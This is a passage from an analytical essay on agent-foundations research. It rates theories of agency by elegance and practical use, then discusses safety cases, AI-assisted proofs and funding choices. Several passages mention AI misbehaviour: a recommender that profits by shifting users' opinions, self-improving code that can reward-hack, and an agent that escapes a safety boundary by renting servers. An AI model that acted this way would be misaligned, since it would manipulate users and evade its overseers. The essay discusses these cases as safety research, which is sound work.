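The redesigned recommender is safe only if its click predictor accurately describes the original user. If engineers train the predictor on people who have already read a hundred angry posts, its predictions will include the effect of those posts. The recommender can then gain from changing users' opinions again, even though the diagram of the intended design would still pass the test. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the predictor on posts that users see one at a time.

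They also point out that many arrows follow from design choices, such as what a system observes and what earns it reward. That is a fair reply for those arrows, but it helps less with the arrows inside a user's mind or with the goals of a trained language model. Engineers know what they rewarded, but a model may have learned to pursue something else, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. A diagram with the training reward as its utility node describes what training encourages, which may differ from what the finished model does.

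Even a correct diagram does not show how strong an incentive is. The recommender's path from posts to opinions to clicks looks the same whether changing opinions brings 40 extra clicks or a fraction of one. Diagrams are also poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time.

Richens and Everitt offer a partial solution. If capable agents must have learned causal models, researchers might extract those models instead of drawing diagrams by hand. But the method in their proof requires someone to list the relevant variables and see how the agent would respond to changes in each. In the umbrella example, the observer already knew that rain was the relevant variable and had a wizard who could change it.

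## The cases side by side, with four that are often left out

The six theories so far are ones that agent foundations researchers often discuss, so they are a poor sample of theories of agency in general. Adding four more makes the sample a little less hand-picked, though these four were also chosen by hand.

Game theory covers agents whose best choice depends on what others choose. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has one, if players may randomise. According to Sylvia Nasar's biography of Nash, von Neumann called the result trivial, "just a fixed point theorem". In the 1990s economists used game theory to design auctions of radio licences for the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC's *Completed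 Spectrum Auctions* lists $617 million from the first, in July 1994, and about $18.5 billion from the first six, which ended by May 1996. Economists also improved the existing practice of kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. *A Comprehensive Review of Strategies to Advance Kidney Exchange Programs* (van de Laar, de Heus and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1986 proposal and a South Korean programme of 1991. Exchanges provided a fifth of living-donor kidney transplants for US adults in 2021, according to *Kidney Paired Donation (KPD) in Brazil*.

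Belief-desire-intention (BDI) logics describe an agent by what it believes, wants and has committed itself to doing. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that an intention is a commitment that rules out other options, not just a strong desire. Logicians then tried to write rules for such commitments, but the simplest logics treated expected side effects as intended. They implied that a patient who intends to have a tooth filled, and believes it will hurt, also intends the pain. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff added restrictions to avoid this, and offered several versions of their logic instead of one. In 1996 Rao complained of a large gap between the logics and working systems, partly because reasoning in the logics was complex. Programmers had more success with the three concepts than with the logic. BDI programs diagnosed faults in a simulated Space Shuttle and sequenced aircraft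 in trials at Sydney airport, but they stored beliefs and intentions as ordinary data.

The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed in 2006, is meant to cover anything that keeps itself in existence. Such a system must avoid surprising observations, as a fish must avoid finding itself on land. If the system's model gives an observation a probability of 1/8, the surprise is 3 bits. Free energy is the surprise plus a penalty for inaccurate beliefs about the causes, so reducing it keeps surprise low. Friston presented the principle as a possible unified theory of the brain. Experiments can't refute it, just as they can't refute the principle of least action in physics, to which he compared it. Critics considered this a fault. In 2022 Miguel Aguilera and colleagues found that some of its central assumptions held only for a narrow range of simple systems. Researchers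 have used it in robot prototypes and to predict how cultured rat neurons reorganise their connections. Hallgren adopts it as an axiom for comparing theories of agency.

A Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, called the design "conceptually very simple" and admired it for not needing an endless series of methods, each improving the one before. Any proof that a change is useful already takes later changes into account. But the machine can't make an improvement unless it can first prove that the change is useful, and nobody has built one that improves itself usefully this way. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing. Its program rewrote its own code and raised its score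 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, from 20% to 50%.

### The ratings

The ratings below are this reference's own judgement, on the scale from 0 to 3. The elegance scores are for few assumptions, generality, uniqueness and insensitivity, in that order. The use scores are for predicting, building, checking and steering. The reasons follow the same order. A prototype counts even if its builders dropped the theory's main guarantee, as all the builders of approximations to AIXI and the Gödel machine did.

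| Theory | Elegance | Reasons | Use | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2, 3, 3, 2 | Four axioms, some disputed; any chooser; utilities fixed up to units; two separate routes lead to the same form | 2, 3, 1, 3 | Fits most choices between gambles; finance, health, reward models; small tests of AI preferences; much of economics |
| Control theory | 1, 2, 2, 1 | Linear equations and squared errors, partly for convenience; weak on learning; one best controller once the designer sets penalties; some optimal controllers have almost no margin | 2, 3, 3, 3 | Tracks aircraft and spacecraft; PID loops in most plants; stability tests for flight controls; a branch of engineering |
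| Markov decision processes | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Discounting is hard to motivate; hidden states remove the easy method; one solution once the user supplies states and discount; small errors in rewards change values only slightly | 1, 3, 2, 3 | Dopamine, after the fact; roads, games, language models; software that verifies network protocols; reinforcement learning |
| AIXI | 3, 3, 2, 0 | A simplicity prior plus planning; any computable world; unique once the user picks a universal machine; a bad machine reverses its behaviour | 0, 1, 0, 2 | None found; small games; none found; proofs about powerful agents |
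| Logical induction | 3, 2, 1, 2 | One condition on prices; beliefs but not choices; many sets of prices qualify; other limits on traders give related results | 0, 1, 0, 2 | None found; small models trained against simple traders; none found; decision theories that rely on it |
| Causal influence diagrams | 2, 2, 2, 0 | Few parts, but someone must know the true causes; no loops; exact tests once the diagram is right; one missing arrow can reverse them | 1, 2, 1, 2 | MONA experiments; decision analysts' software; toy recommenders; a theorem about world models |
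| Game theory | 2, 3, 1, 1 | Players must expect each other to be rational; any group of agents; often many equilibria; slight doubts can reverse the outcome | 2, 3, 2, 3 | Bidding in bond and electricity markets; auctions, kidneys, online advertising; faults found in an auction design; much of economics |
| BDI logics | 1, 2, 1, 1 | Extra restrictions to avoid side effects; agents that plan; several rival versions; some results depend on the version | 1, 2, 1, 2 | Simulated pilots; diagnosis and air traffic; trial checks of agent programs; BDI programming languages |
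| Free energy principle | 2, 3, 1, 0 | One principle plus a doubtful split between system and surroundings; anything that persists; many models fit one behaviour; small asymmetries break key assumptions | 1, 1, 0, 2 | Cultured neurons; robot prototypes; none known; research on active inference |
| Gödel machine | 2, 3, 2, 1 | Someone must supply axioms about the world; any goal one can formalise; depends on axioms and first proof searcher; optimality survives a new searcher, but behaviour may not | 0, 1, 0, 2 | None found; versions that test instead of proving; none found; a theorem for a later system |

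Game theory scores low on insensitivity because of cases like the chain-store game, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) describes in its background paper on that year's economics prize. A chain has branches in many towns, and in each town a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. A price war costs the chain money, so it has no reason to fight in the last town. Everyone knows this, so it has no reason to fight in the second-last town either, and by the same reasoning it never fights and every rival enters. But if the rivals think there is even a small chance that the chain enjoys fighting, the chain profits by fighting early to scare off the rest.

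Schmidhuber's Gödel machine gets a 2 for steering because of its successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores a self-rewriting program by how well its descendants perform. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the successor's designers proved, under certain assumptions, that knowing the descendants' performance perfectly would be enough to simulate the Gödel machine. In practice, the successor can only estimate that performance.

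### The correlation

One way to compare the ten theories without adding up their scores is to rank them on each feature of elegance and then order them by their average rank. Tied theories get the average of the places they share. Ranking the theories the same way on predicting, building and checking gives an order for practical use.

| Theory | Rank for elegance | Rank for practical use |
|---|---|---|
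| Expected utility | 1 | 3 |
| AIXI | 2 | 9 |
| Gödel machine | 3 | 9 |
| Markov decision processes | 4 | 4 |
| Logical induction | 5 | 9 |
| Game theory | 6 | 2 |
| Free energy principle | 7 | 7 |
| Causal influence diagrams | 8 | 5.5 |
| Control theory | 9 | 1 |
| BDI logics | 10 | 5.5 |

A rank correlation is 1 if two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Here it is −0.30, so the more elegant theories tended to be slightly less useful. This result depends a good deal on what one counts.

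| Version | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| All ten theories | −0.30 |
| Generality left out of elegance | −0.12 |
| Steering other research counted as use | −0.30 |
| Two youngest theories removed (logical induction, free energy principle) | −0.28 |
| Control theory removed | −0.11 |
| Only the six theories from before 2000 | 0.20 |

Leaving generality out of the measure of elegance weakens the negative correlation, because much of the elegance of AIXI, the Gödel machine and the free energy principle comes from covering nearly everything. Counting steering as use changes nothing, because the four theories with the most practical use are also the four that whole fields rely on. Including control theory matters more than any of these choices, because it ranks second to last for elegance and first for use. Without it, most of the correlation disappears.

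A different judge could easily get a different correlation, too. Many people would rate the assumptions of a simple feedback loop as more natural than the 1 given here, and raising that one score to 2 changes the overall correlation from −0.30 to −0.20.

Even perfectly accurate ratings of so few theories would prove little, because with five theories only a perfect correlation passes the usual statistical test. Researchers conventionally take a correlation seriously if chance would produce one at least as strong, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. Five theories can be ranked in 120 orders. Only one order matches a given ranking exactly and only one reverses it, so chance produces a correlation of 1 or −1 in 2 cases out of 120, or 1.7%. Swapping two neighbours in a perfect match lowers the correlation to 0.9, and chance produces one at least that strong, in either direction, in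 10 cases out of 120, or 8.3%.

With ten theories, a correlation has to be about 0.65 or stronger, in either direction, to be statistically significant, and −0.30 is well short of that. It is compatible with true correlations from roughly −0.8 to 0.4. If the true correlation between elegance and usefulness were 0.4, which would be worth knowing, a sample of ten would give a significant result only about one time in five. These calculations also assume a random sample and independent cases. Game theory and Markov decision processes both build on expected utility, and AIXI builds on the planning method used in Markov decision processes, so there are effectively fewer than ten independent cases.

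### Other predictors of use

If elegance is a poor guide to usefulness, something else may be a better one. Four candidates come up repeatedly in the histories of these theories: whether the answer takes little computation, whether the method still works when its assumptions are false, whether people can measure its inputs, and whether a customer already had a problem for it to solve.

Needing little computation clearly helped control theory. Hallgren suggests that its models of agency stayed so minimal because engineers needed reliable goal-seeking that took little computing. At the other extreme, Schmidhuber estimated that the time-limited version of AIXI is slowed by a factor of far more than 10^1000. A Gödel machine could in principle remove such a slowdown, but only after proving that the faster method works.

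The range of practical computations also changes. Finding the best set of kidney swaps among hundreds of pairs is a hard computing problem, but exchanges now solve it routinely with integer programming, a standard method for choosing among whole-number options. The FCC's 2017 auction, which moved radio frequencies from television to mobile internet, involved more than a million constraints on where the remaining stations could go, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that a feasible version of the Gödel machine "remained elusive" until language models could write code. Later versions relaxed the requirement for proof, so advances in computing revived only part of the theory.

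The most elegant auction tolerates false assumptions less well than the auctions governments use. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, bidders state what each combination of licences is worth to them. The auctioneer picks the most valuable allocation and charges each winner for the loss its presence causes the other bidders. In simple settings, every bidder does best by reporting its true values, and the licences go to the bidders who value them most.

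The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives an example in which the VCG auction goes wrong. A phone company would pay $2 million for two neighbouring licences but nothing for either alone. A rival would pay $1 million for the pair or half a million for one. If both bid honestly, the company wins the pair and pays $1 million. But if the rival bids $2 million for one licence and, under a false name, $2 million for the other, its two bids win both licences. If either one were removed, the remaining bidders could get at most $2 million of stated value, which they already get with it, so the rival pays nothing. The auction is efficient only if nobody bids under two names or colludes, and such tricks are most dangerous when licences are worth more together than separately.

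The FCC instead sold its licences in a simultaneous multiple-round auction. Bidders raise their bids on many licences at once, can see the highest bids after each round, and must stay active or lose the right to bid later. The Academy says that existing theory could "only provide basic insights" into such sales and that designers needed intuition to fill the gaps. In this format, a company that wants two neighbouring licences may end up paying for just one. Despite this known flaw, the format became the dominant design.

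Some failures lie outside the theory. The Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Spectrum* recounts that, after an auction that began in 2014, two bidders paid for some of their licences and defaulted on 197 others. The FCC couldn't resell them for years, partly because its authority to hold auctions had lapsed. In June 2026 it sold 200 licences from the earlier auction. The FCC (2026) reports 17 bidders and 72 rounds, and the FCC's *Winning Bidders Announced for Auction 113* (2026) gives the total as about $3.57 billion.

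The Darwin Gödel Machine also gained by giving up a guarantee. Zhang and colleagues argue that proof is impossible in practice because the effect of a change depends on details nobody can formalise. A tool for running tests, for example, may help one program and confuse another. Their method works as follows:

1. Pick a program from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
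2. Have it study its own failures, propose one new feature and write that feature into its own code.
3. Test the new version on coding tasks, starting with ten easy checks of whether it can still edit code.
4. Keep any version that can, even if its score is lower, because a later version may build on it.

After 80 rounds, the best program had better editing tools and reviewed its own work. Only the code around the language model changed. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) let programs learn from comparing several attempts instead of from one failure. Its program raised a small model's score on Polyglot, a set of coding problems in several languages, from 50.8% to 93.3%, and a larger model scored 96.9% with the same code.

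Schmidhuber had already considered testing in 2003. His earlier programs kept a change only if their measured rewards continued to improve, and he called the Gödel machine "theoretically much more powerful" because it required proof. He was right about the theory, but testing is what worked, although it leaves room for reward hacking.

Measurable inputs help to explain why game theory did well in auctions. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences attributes that success to how easily players, strategies and outcomes can be identified. The inputs to kidney exchanges are even easier to measure, because laboratories can test blood groups and antibodies. But measurable inputs aren't enough, because a logical inductor needs only a growing list of theorems, which any computer can supply, and nobody has found a practical use for one.

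Several of these theories became tools because they had customers. Auctions of many related items were an obscure part of economics until the US government decided in 1993 to sell radio licences. Kidney exchange also had an obvious benefit. *Economic Evaluations of Kidney Paired Donation, ABO-Incompatible Kidney Transplantation, and Maintenance Dialysis* cites an estimate that each transplant arranged this way saves about $100,000 compared with long-term dialysis. But Wiener's predictor had the US military as a customer and Beer's Cybersyn had the Chilean government, and neither system came into full use.

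In the next table, 2 means yes, 1 means partly and 0 means no. The scores are again this reference's own judgements. A customer is someone outside the research field who had a problem and the means to use a solution when the theory was new. Game theory gets a 1 because the FCC became a customer only decades later.

| Theory | Cheap to compute | Tolerates false assumptions | Measurable inputs | Customer waiting |
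|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control theory | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Game theory | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected utility | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Markov decision processes | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Causal influence diagrams | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| BDI logics | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Free energy principle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AIXI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logical induction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Gödel machine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correlation with practical use, all ten** | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
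| **Correlation, six from before 2000** | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

All four predictors do far better than elegance across the ten theories, and three of them pass the 0.65 threshold. But they do so mostly because of the gap between old and new theories. The four theories from 2000 or later are the least useful, and they also score low on nearly everything else in the table. Among the six older theories, needing little computation and elegance both have a correlation of 0.20 with use, and having a customer has none. Tolerance for false assumptions predicts use best in this group, although with six cases a correlation would have to be about 0.89 to pass.

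Age correlates with practical use more strongly than any of them, at 0.90 if one dates expected utility theory from Bernoulli in 1738, control theory from Maxwell in 1868 and causal influence diagrams from the first influence diagrams in 1973. Older theories have had more time to be put to use, and people may have forgotten the old ones that never were. It is also possible that theorists since 2000 have aimed at ideal agents nobody can build, in which case their theories won't become more useful with time. Ten theories are too few to distinguish these explanations.

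The comparison is also unfair to elegance in one respect, because whoever scores a theory for tolerance or ease of use already knows whether it worked. A theory that engineers use every day is bound to look tolerant and easy to use. Someone could have answered only the question about customers when the theory was new, and the answers did not predict which of the older theories would prove useful.

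## Choosing research directions in agent foundations

People who fund or do research in agent foundations have to choose directions now, because they can't wait eighty years to see which theories prove useful. They rely on arguments about what kind of theory is needed and how much time is left.

### The field's first agenda

For most of its history, agent foundations was largely the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2014 Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out MIRI's research agenda, looking for problems that nobody would know how to solve even with unlimited computing power. Soares explained the idea with chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a program could choose moves by searching ahead, and a computer with unlimited power could have played perfectly by searching to the end of the game. No computer beat the world champion until 1997, but in the meantime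 programmers knew that they were approximating this full search.

MIRI thought nobody had an equivalent description of safe AI. Its open problems included how an agent should reason about a world that contains it, how it should assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, and how it can trust a successor smarter than itself. Another was how to make an agent corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. In 2016, logical induction was a major advance on the problem of unproved claims. In 2018, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant regrouped the open questions around embedded agency.

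The same year, MIRI announced that it was putting much of its effort into new research that it would keep private. At the end of 2020 it reported that this research had largely failed. In 2024 it made policy and public communication its priorities, and its agent foundations researchers left to work independently. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had come to doubt that such work would produce significant results in time. Vanessa Kosoy, who expects AI to arrive somewhat later than they do, disagrees with the change. She argues that regulation can only delay AI, and that researchers would still need to use the delay to develop a theory.

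Open Philanthropy first assessed the agenda in 2016, when its advisers and several outside academics read a selection of MIRI's papers. It concluded that the research had limited potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other work it might support, and likened the papers to what an intelligent graduate student might produce unsupervised in one to three years. After the favourable review of logical induction, it gave MIRI much more money, and in 2020 it recommended about $7.7 million over two years. The foundation had changed its mind about the quality of the mathematics, but still had no direct evidence that anyone could use it.

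By 2026 the work had spread across several small groups. Alex Altair leads Dovetail, which does mathematical research on the nature of agents. Kosoy develops a mathematical theory of learning agents, and in January 2026 she invited researchers to apply for her mentorship through the PIBBSS fellowship. Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter extend AIXI, and Tom Everitt and his colleagues work on causal models of agents. These groups share a broad hope that a precise account of agents will reveal which safe designs are possible, but they disagree about which mathematics to use.

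### Altair and his critics

Altair argues in *Agent foundations* that research on AI reverses the usual order of science. A chemist observes how substances behave and looks for the laws that govern them. AI researchers already know the laws, because they wrote the learning algorithms, and want to know what will happen, such as what fraction of powerful systems will seek resources as a means to other goals. Altair thinks that answering such questions takes a better understanding of existing information, and that more observations wouldn't help.

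Altair accepts that a theorist needs some relevant experience. Archimedes could not have worked out the theory of computation, because nothing in his life would have pointed him to the concept of a computing machine. But Altair thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have done it without knowing anything about transistors. He believes that today's researchers have had enough experience with agents to develop a theory of them.

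Alex_Altair and Elizabeth discuss what success would look like in a conversation about how fields acquire shared methods. Altair's models are Turing's definition of computation and Shannon's definition of information. Shannon wanted a measure of uncertainty that changes smoothly with the probabilities, grows with the number of equally likely options, and adds up when someone splits one choice into several. Only one formula satisfies these conditions, apart from the choice of unit:

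*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each option. A choice among eight equally likely options gives 3 bits, the same as three yes-or-no choices in a row. Altair says that readers of Turing and Shannon quickly saw that the definitions were right, although neither man was trying to predict a phenomenon. He expects agent foundations to find its central concept in the same way.

Elizabeth asked whether agent foundations was already reducing anyone's confusion, and Altair said it wasn't. He also conceded that people can feel less confused even when their beliefs make no sense. That is a serious problem if the only test of a theory is whether readers agree with it. Shannon's theory had a further test. It implied a maximum rate for reliable communication over a noisy channel, and engineers could measure how close their codes came to that rate.

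The anonymous critic who answered Altair at length wants tests of that kind now. People are at least partly agents, and anyone can easily run experiments on current AI models. If a theory has no implications for either, the critic sees no reason to trust it about the first dangerously powerful systems. The critic also says that Altair can't work out by thinking alone how far, if at all, real people and real AI systems behave like agents. Even a correct theorem can be irrelevant in practice. For example, complexity theory counts an algorithm that needs 10^30 × *n*² steps for an input of size *n* as efficient, but no one could run it.

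In the original post, Altair gave two examples of theory that succeeded without trial and error. Cosmologists developed a precise account of the early universe without being able to experiment on it, and nuclear physicists got the first chain reactions mostly right on the first try. Both examples support the critic more than Altair allows. Cosmologists tested their predictions against telescope data, and Enrico Fermi's group got the first reactor right in 1942 because they had already measured many smaller piles of uranium and graphite. Turing and Shannon are better examples, although both are famous successes, and theories that failed are less likely to be remembered.

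Kosoy's position is somewhere between the two. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a collection of notes, she writes that she would want a detailed mathematical theory before trusting that a superintelligent AI was aligned with her goals. She would also want researchers to have checked the theory's assumptions with computational experiments and knowledge from sciences such as physics and evolutionary biology. This seems the most reasonable of the three positions, because the claim that a theorem applies to a particular machine needs experimental support even though the theorem itself doesn't.

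### Wyeth's three standards

Wyeth proposes a way to judge a theory before anyone can build on it. He asks three questions:

1. Are its definitions robust? Arbitrary choices in the mathematics should not change the main results.
2. Can its parameters be learned? An agent should be able to set whatever the theory leaves open by interacting with the world.
3. Does it have a continuous form? Engineers should be able to improve an approximation by many small adjustments, as they do when they train a neural network.

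The later standards can make up for failures on the earlier ones. For example, AIXI can behave terribly with a bad universal machine, but Wyeth suspects that a long record of other agents' experience would correct this. He requires only that a theory's developers have some idea of how it could eventually meet all three standards.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a good test. The theory is for agents in a world too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe completely. A hypothesis can give a range of probabilities for each event instead of a single one, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case.

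Suppose a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella knows only that the chance of rain is between 0.4 and 0.7. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever happens. Leaving it at home is worth 6 if the chance of rain is 0.4 but only 3 if it is 0.7, so the walker takes it. If the range were 0.3 to 0.45, leaving the umbrella would be worth at least 5.5, so the walker would leave it.

The theory does fairly well on robustness. Kosoy and Appel described its beliefs both as sets of probabilities and as rules that assign a value to each possible utility function, and proved that the two descriptions match. This is weaker evidence than the agreement between Turing machines and the lambda calculus, because the same people designed both descriptions to fit. The answer can also depend on exactly where a range ends. In the example, the walker's choice changes when the upper end passes 0.5.

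Long-run frequencies are one way to set the range. If the share of rainy days keeps drifting between 0.4 and 0.7, those are natural limits. But nobody has an infinite record of the weather, so the walker would still have to guess.

The theory's strongest results are about learning. In 2024 Kosoy studied an agent that repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs it can predict only within certain limits. She proved that, in suitable cases, its total loss from not knowing the limits in advance grows roughly as the square root of the number of choices. An agent that makes 10,000 choices instead of 100 therefore loses about 10 times as much in total, but only about a tenth as much per choice. Such guarantees don't cover mistakes the agent can't undo, called traps, which matter a great deal for safety because the worst accidents are irreversible.

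No one has published a continuous form of infra-Bayesianism that engineers could use to train a large model. The calculation may be feasible, since gradient methods can often find the best worst case over a simple range of possibilities. Developers already train networks against artificial opponents that look for their weaknesses, but that practice doesn't come from infra-Bayesianism or carry its guarantees. Kosoy has declined to speculate publicly about practical implementations because she thinks the information could be dangerous. That may be prudent, but funders therefore can't judge from public work how close the theory is to meeting the third standard.

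Wyeth says he doesn't know infra-Bayesianism well enough to judge it, but sees no reason in principle why it couldn't meet all three standards. He is less happy with its focus on the worst case. He advises the field that decision theory from five years ago should typically be turning into machine learning papers today, and infra-Bayesianism is already a little late by that schedule.

### Where a system ends

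A different argument for agent foundations comes from safety engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. In September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration because more capable AI brings new kinds of complexity.

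Long (2026) argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers can't simply apply their methods to advanced AI, because they run into the unsolved scientific questions that agent foundations studies. Long is a doctoral student in the safety assurance community at the University of York, so he knows these methods firsthand.

Engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment. For a delivery robot, the motor and brakes are inside and the pavement is outside. They then specify the conditions in which the system must be safe, such as dry pavements and speeds below 10 kilometres an hour. According to Long, if the boundary is too small, nobody deals with some of the risks the designer is responsible for, and if it is too large, the designer has to answer for things they can't control.

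It is hard to avoid both mistakes with an AI agent that can write programs and rent computers. If the agent starts a program on a rented server outside the boundary, the safety case doesn't cover whatever that program does. If the boundary includes every computer the agent might use, it could include most of the internet. The agent can also change its surroundings, so it may not stay within the conditions the engineers specified. One of the basic questions of embedded agency is where an agent ends and its environment begins.

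Kenton and colleagues' experimental test for agents helps a little, but its results can differ between a frozen network and the process that trained it.

Long's argument is a good reason to think the questions matter, but a weaker reason to fund theorems about them. A developer could instead make the boundary clear by blocking the agent from renting servers, which requires no theory of agency. This works only while the restrictions hold and the agent remains useful under them.

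Others doubt that researchers should imitate safety engineering at all. One objection is that safety engineers mostly manage complicated machines they understand piece by piece, while an AI developer may face a system that works against its overseers and that no one understands in detail. *Embedded agency as a lens on LLM systems* is pessimistic about strong assurances for language models, because nobody designed the models to be formally verifiable. It also doubts that such assurances could arrive in time, even if they are possible.

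### When proofs are cheap

When MIRI wrote its agenda, a theorem could take a skilled person months or years to prove. That changed in 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's language model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that the formal proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) says that language models can now produce a decent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human help.

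Terence Tao describes a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) concludes that the main bottleneck is now imagination. If so, the scarce skill in agent foundations is choosing which definitions to try and which problems to solve.

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes his second-best theorem, which took only a few pages to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding concepts that made it easy to state. He later used one of those definitions to solve a well-known problem, and the solution did far more for his reputation. He complains that in his profession "definitions are worth zero points". A funder who counts theorems would also give no credit for definitions, and that mistake is more serious now that theorems take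 little effort to produce.

It is uncertain whether people will keep choosing research directions. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. In *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, Borretti (2026) expects AI to surpass people in taste as well, so that people will get better results by giving it a proof checker and leaving it alone than by directing it.

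Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, replies that a machine can help evaluate questions but can't decide what matters to people. Most theorems have no direct practical application, he says, so their importance comes from the value people give them. This is a good defence of pure mathematics, but it only partly applies to agent foundations. People can decide that they want AI systems that accept correction, but they can't decide whether a particular definition of corrigibility describes such a system, and an AI might become better than any person at finding the right definition.

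People would still have to understand the definition. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) assumes that AI will soon surpass people in most or all of mathematics. He hopes that human understanding can still deepen, but fears that it will stall if universities don't adapt. That would be a cultural loss for pure mathematics and a danger in AI safety, where a proof that a system meets a definition gives little assurance if nobody can tell whether the definition is the right one.

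Faster proofs may also help people choose definitions. Suppose one candidate definition in fifty is good, and testing a candidate means working out its consequences. If that takes three months, a researcher can test four candidates a year and has an 8% chance of finding a good one. If AI reduces the time to a week, the researcher can test about fifty a year, and the chance rises to 64%. But this works only if the researcher can recognise a good definition from its consequences. Garrabrant and colleagues had a list of 17 properties they wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, but nobody has an equally clear list for agency.

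The startup Resolution has begun to use AI on this scale for safety theory. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how it translated a theorem called resolution of singularities into Lean. The theorem shows how to replace a shape that has sharp points or crosses itself with a smooth one. Researchers use it in singular learning theory, which relates the shape of a network's error surface to how well the network generalises. A researcher first worked with AI agents on a 112-page plan. Other agents then carried it out in about a week, writing about 600,000 lines at an estimated cost of $135,000.

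Resolution has already used the result to extend parts of singular learning theory. The agents did a great deal of careful work, but a person had chosen the problem, Heisuke Hironaka had proved the theorem in 1964, and the plan closely followed the published literature.

Agent foundations researchers have reported more modest benefits. In a 2026 online discussion, a researcher who works with David Lorell said that AI was most useful for finding known facts and writing code, and could occasionally finish a proof that was technical but conceptually simple. For anything new it was "almost always useless", because it put relevant-sounding words together without making sense. The researcher said newer models were better at the tasks older ones could already do, but that it was too early to judge them on new theory. These comments are anecdotal, and AI has improved quickly since, but they fit the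 idea that stating the problem is the hard part of this field, since AI's famous successes in mathematics began with problems that people had already stated precisely.

### Two projects for the same money

Suppose a funder can spend $1 million on one of two projects. The first is an elegant long shot, a search for the right definition of corrigibility. If the approach can work at all, it has a 10% chance of succeeding each year until it does, and success is worth 100 units. The second is a plain test of whether a new training method reduces cheating on coding tasks. It takes two years and has a 50% chance of success, which is worth 6 units, so its expected value is 3 units.

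Success is worth nothing if it comes after developers have built the systems it was meant to make safe. If *p* is the chance that the elegant approach can work and the deadline is *T* years away, its expected value is

100 × *p* × (1 − 0.9^*T*).

| Chance that the elegant approach can work | 3 years left | 10 years left | 20 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 1.4 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
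| 10% | 2.7 | 6.5 | 8.8 |

The plain project is worth 3 in every column. At 2%, it is worth more than the elegant project however distant the deadline. At 5%, the elegant project is worth more only if the deadline is at least about nine years away, and at 10%, only if it is at least about three and a half years away.

These figures assume that a finished theory is useful immediately. johnswentworth favours spending as long as possible on becoming less confused, then using the last 18 to 24 months to build something from the best available understanding. If the funder sets aside two of the ten years for building, the value of the elegant project at 5% falls from 3.3 to 2.8, and the plain project is then worth more.

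Faster research can have the opposite effect. If AI raises the yearly chance of success from 10% to 30%, an elegant project with a 5% chance of being workable is worth 3.3 even with only three years left. But the same progress in AI may have shortened the time left from ten years to three, in which case the two effects almost exactly cancel. If AI speeds up proofs but not the search for definitions, the yearly chance rises less and the shorter deadline matters more.

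Nobody knows the value of *p*. It can't be read off the ratings of the ten theories, and two sensible people could easily choose 2% and 10%. The 100 units are also a guess. If success were worth only 50 units, every figure in the table would be halved, and even with a 10% chance of being workable, the elegant project would need almost nine years to come out ahead.

An early test could matter more than any of these guesses. Suppose the first $100,000 pays for an experiment that every workable approach passes and 90% of unworkable ones fail. Even if *p* is only 2%, an approach that passes has a 17% chance of being workable. The funder spends the other $900,000 only on approaches that pass, so the average cost falls to about $206,000. With ten years left, the elegant project is then worth 6.3 units per million dollars, twice as much as the plain one.

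Altair and his critics disagree about whether such a test exists. For example, a theory of corrigibility might predict which of several small trained agents will let someone switch them off. If the theory's developers can't name any result that would make them give it up, the funder has to pay the full million to find out whether it works.
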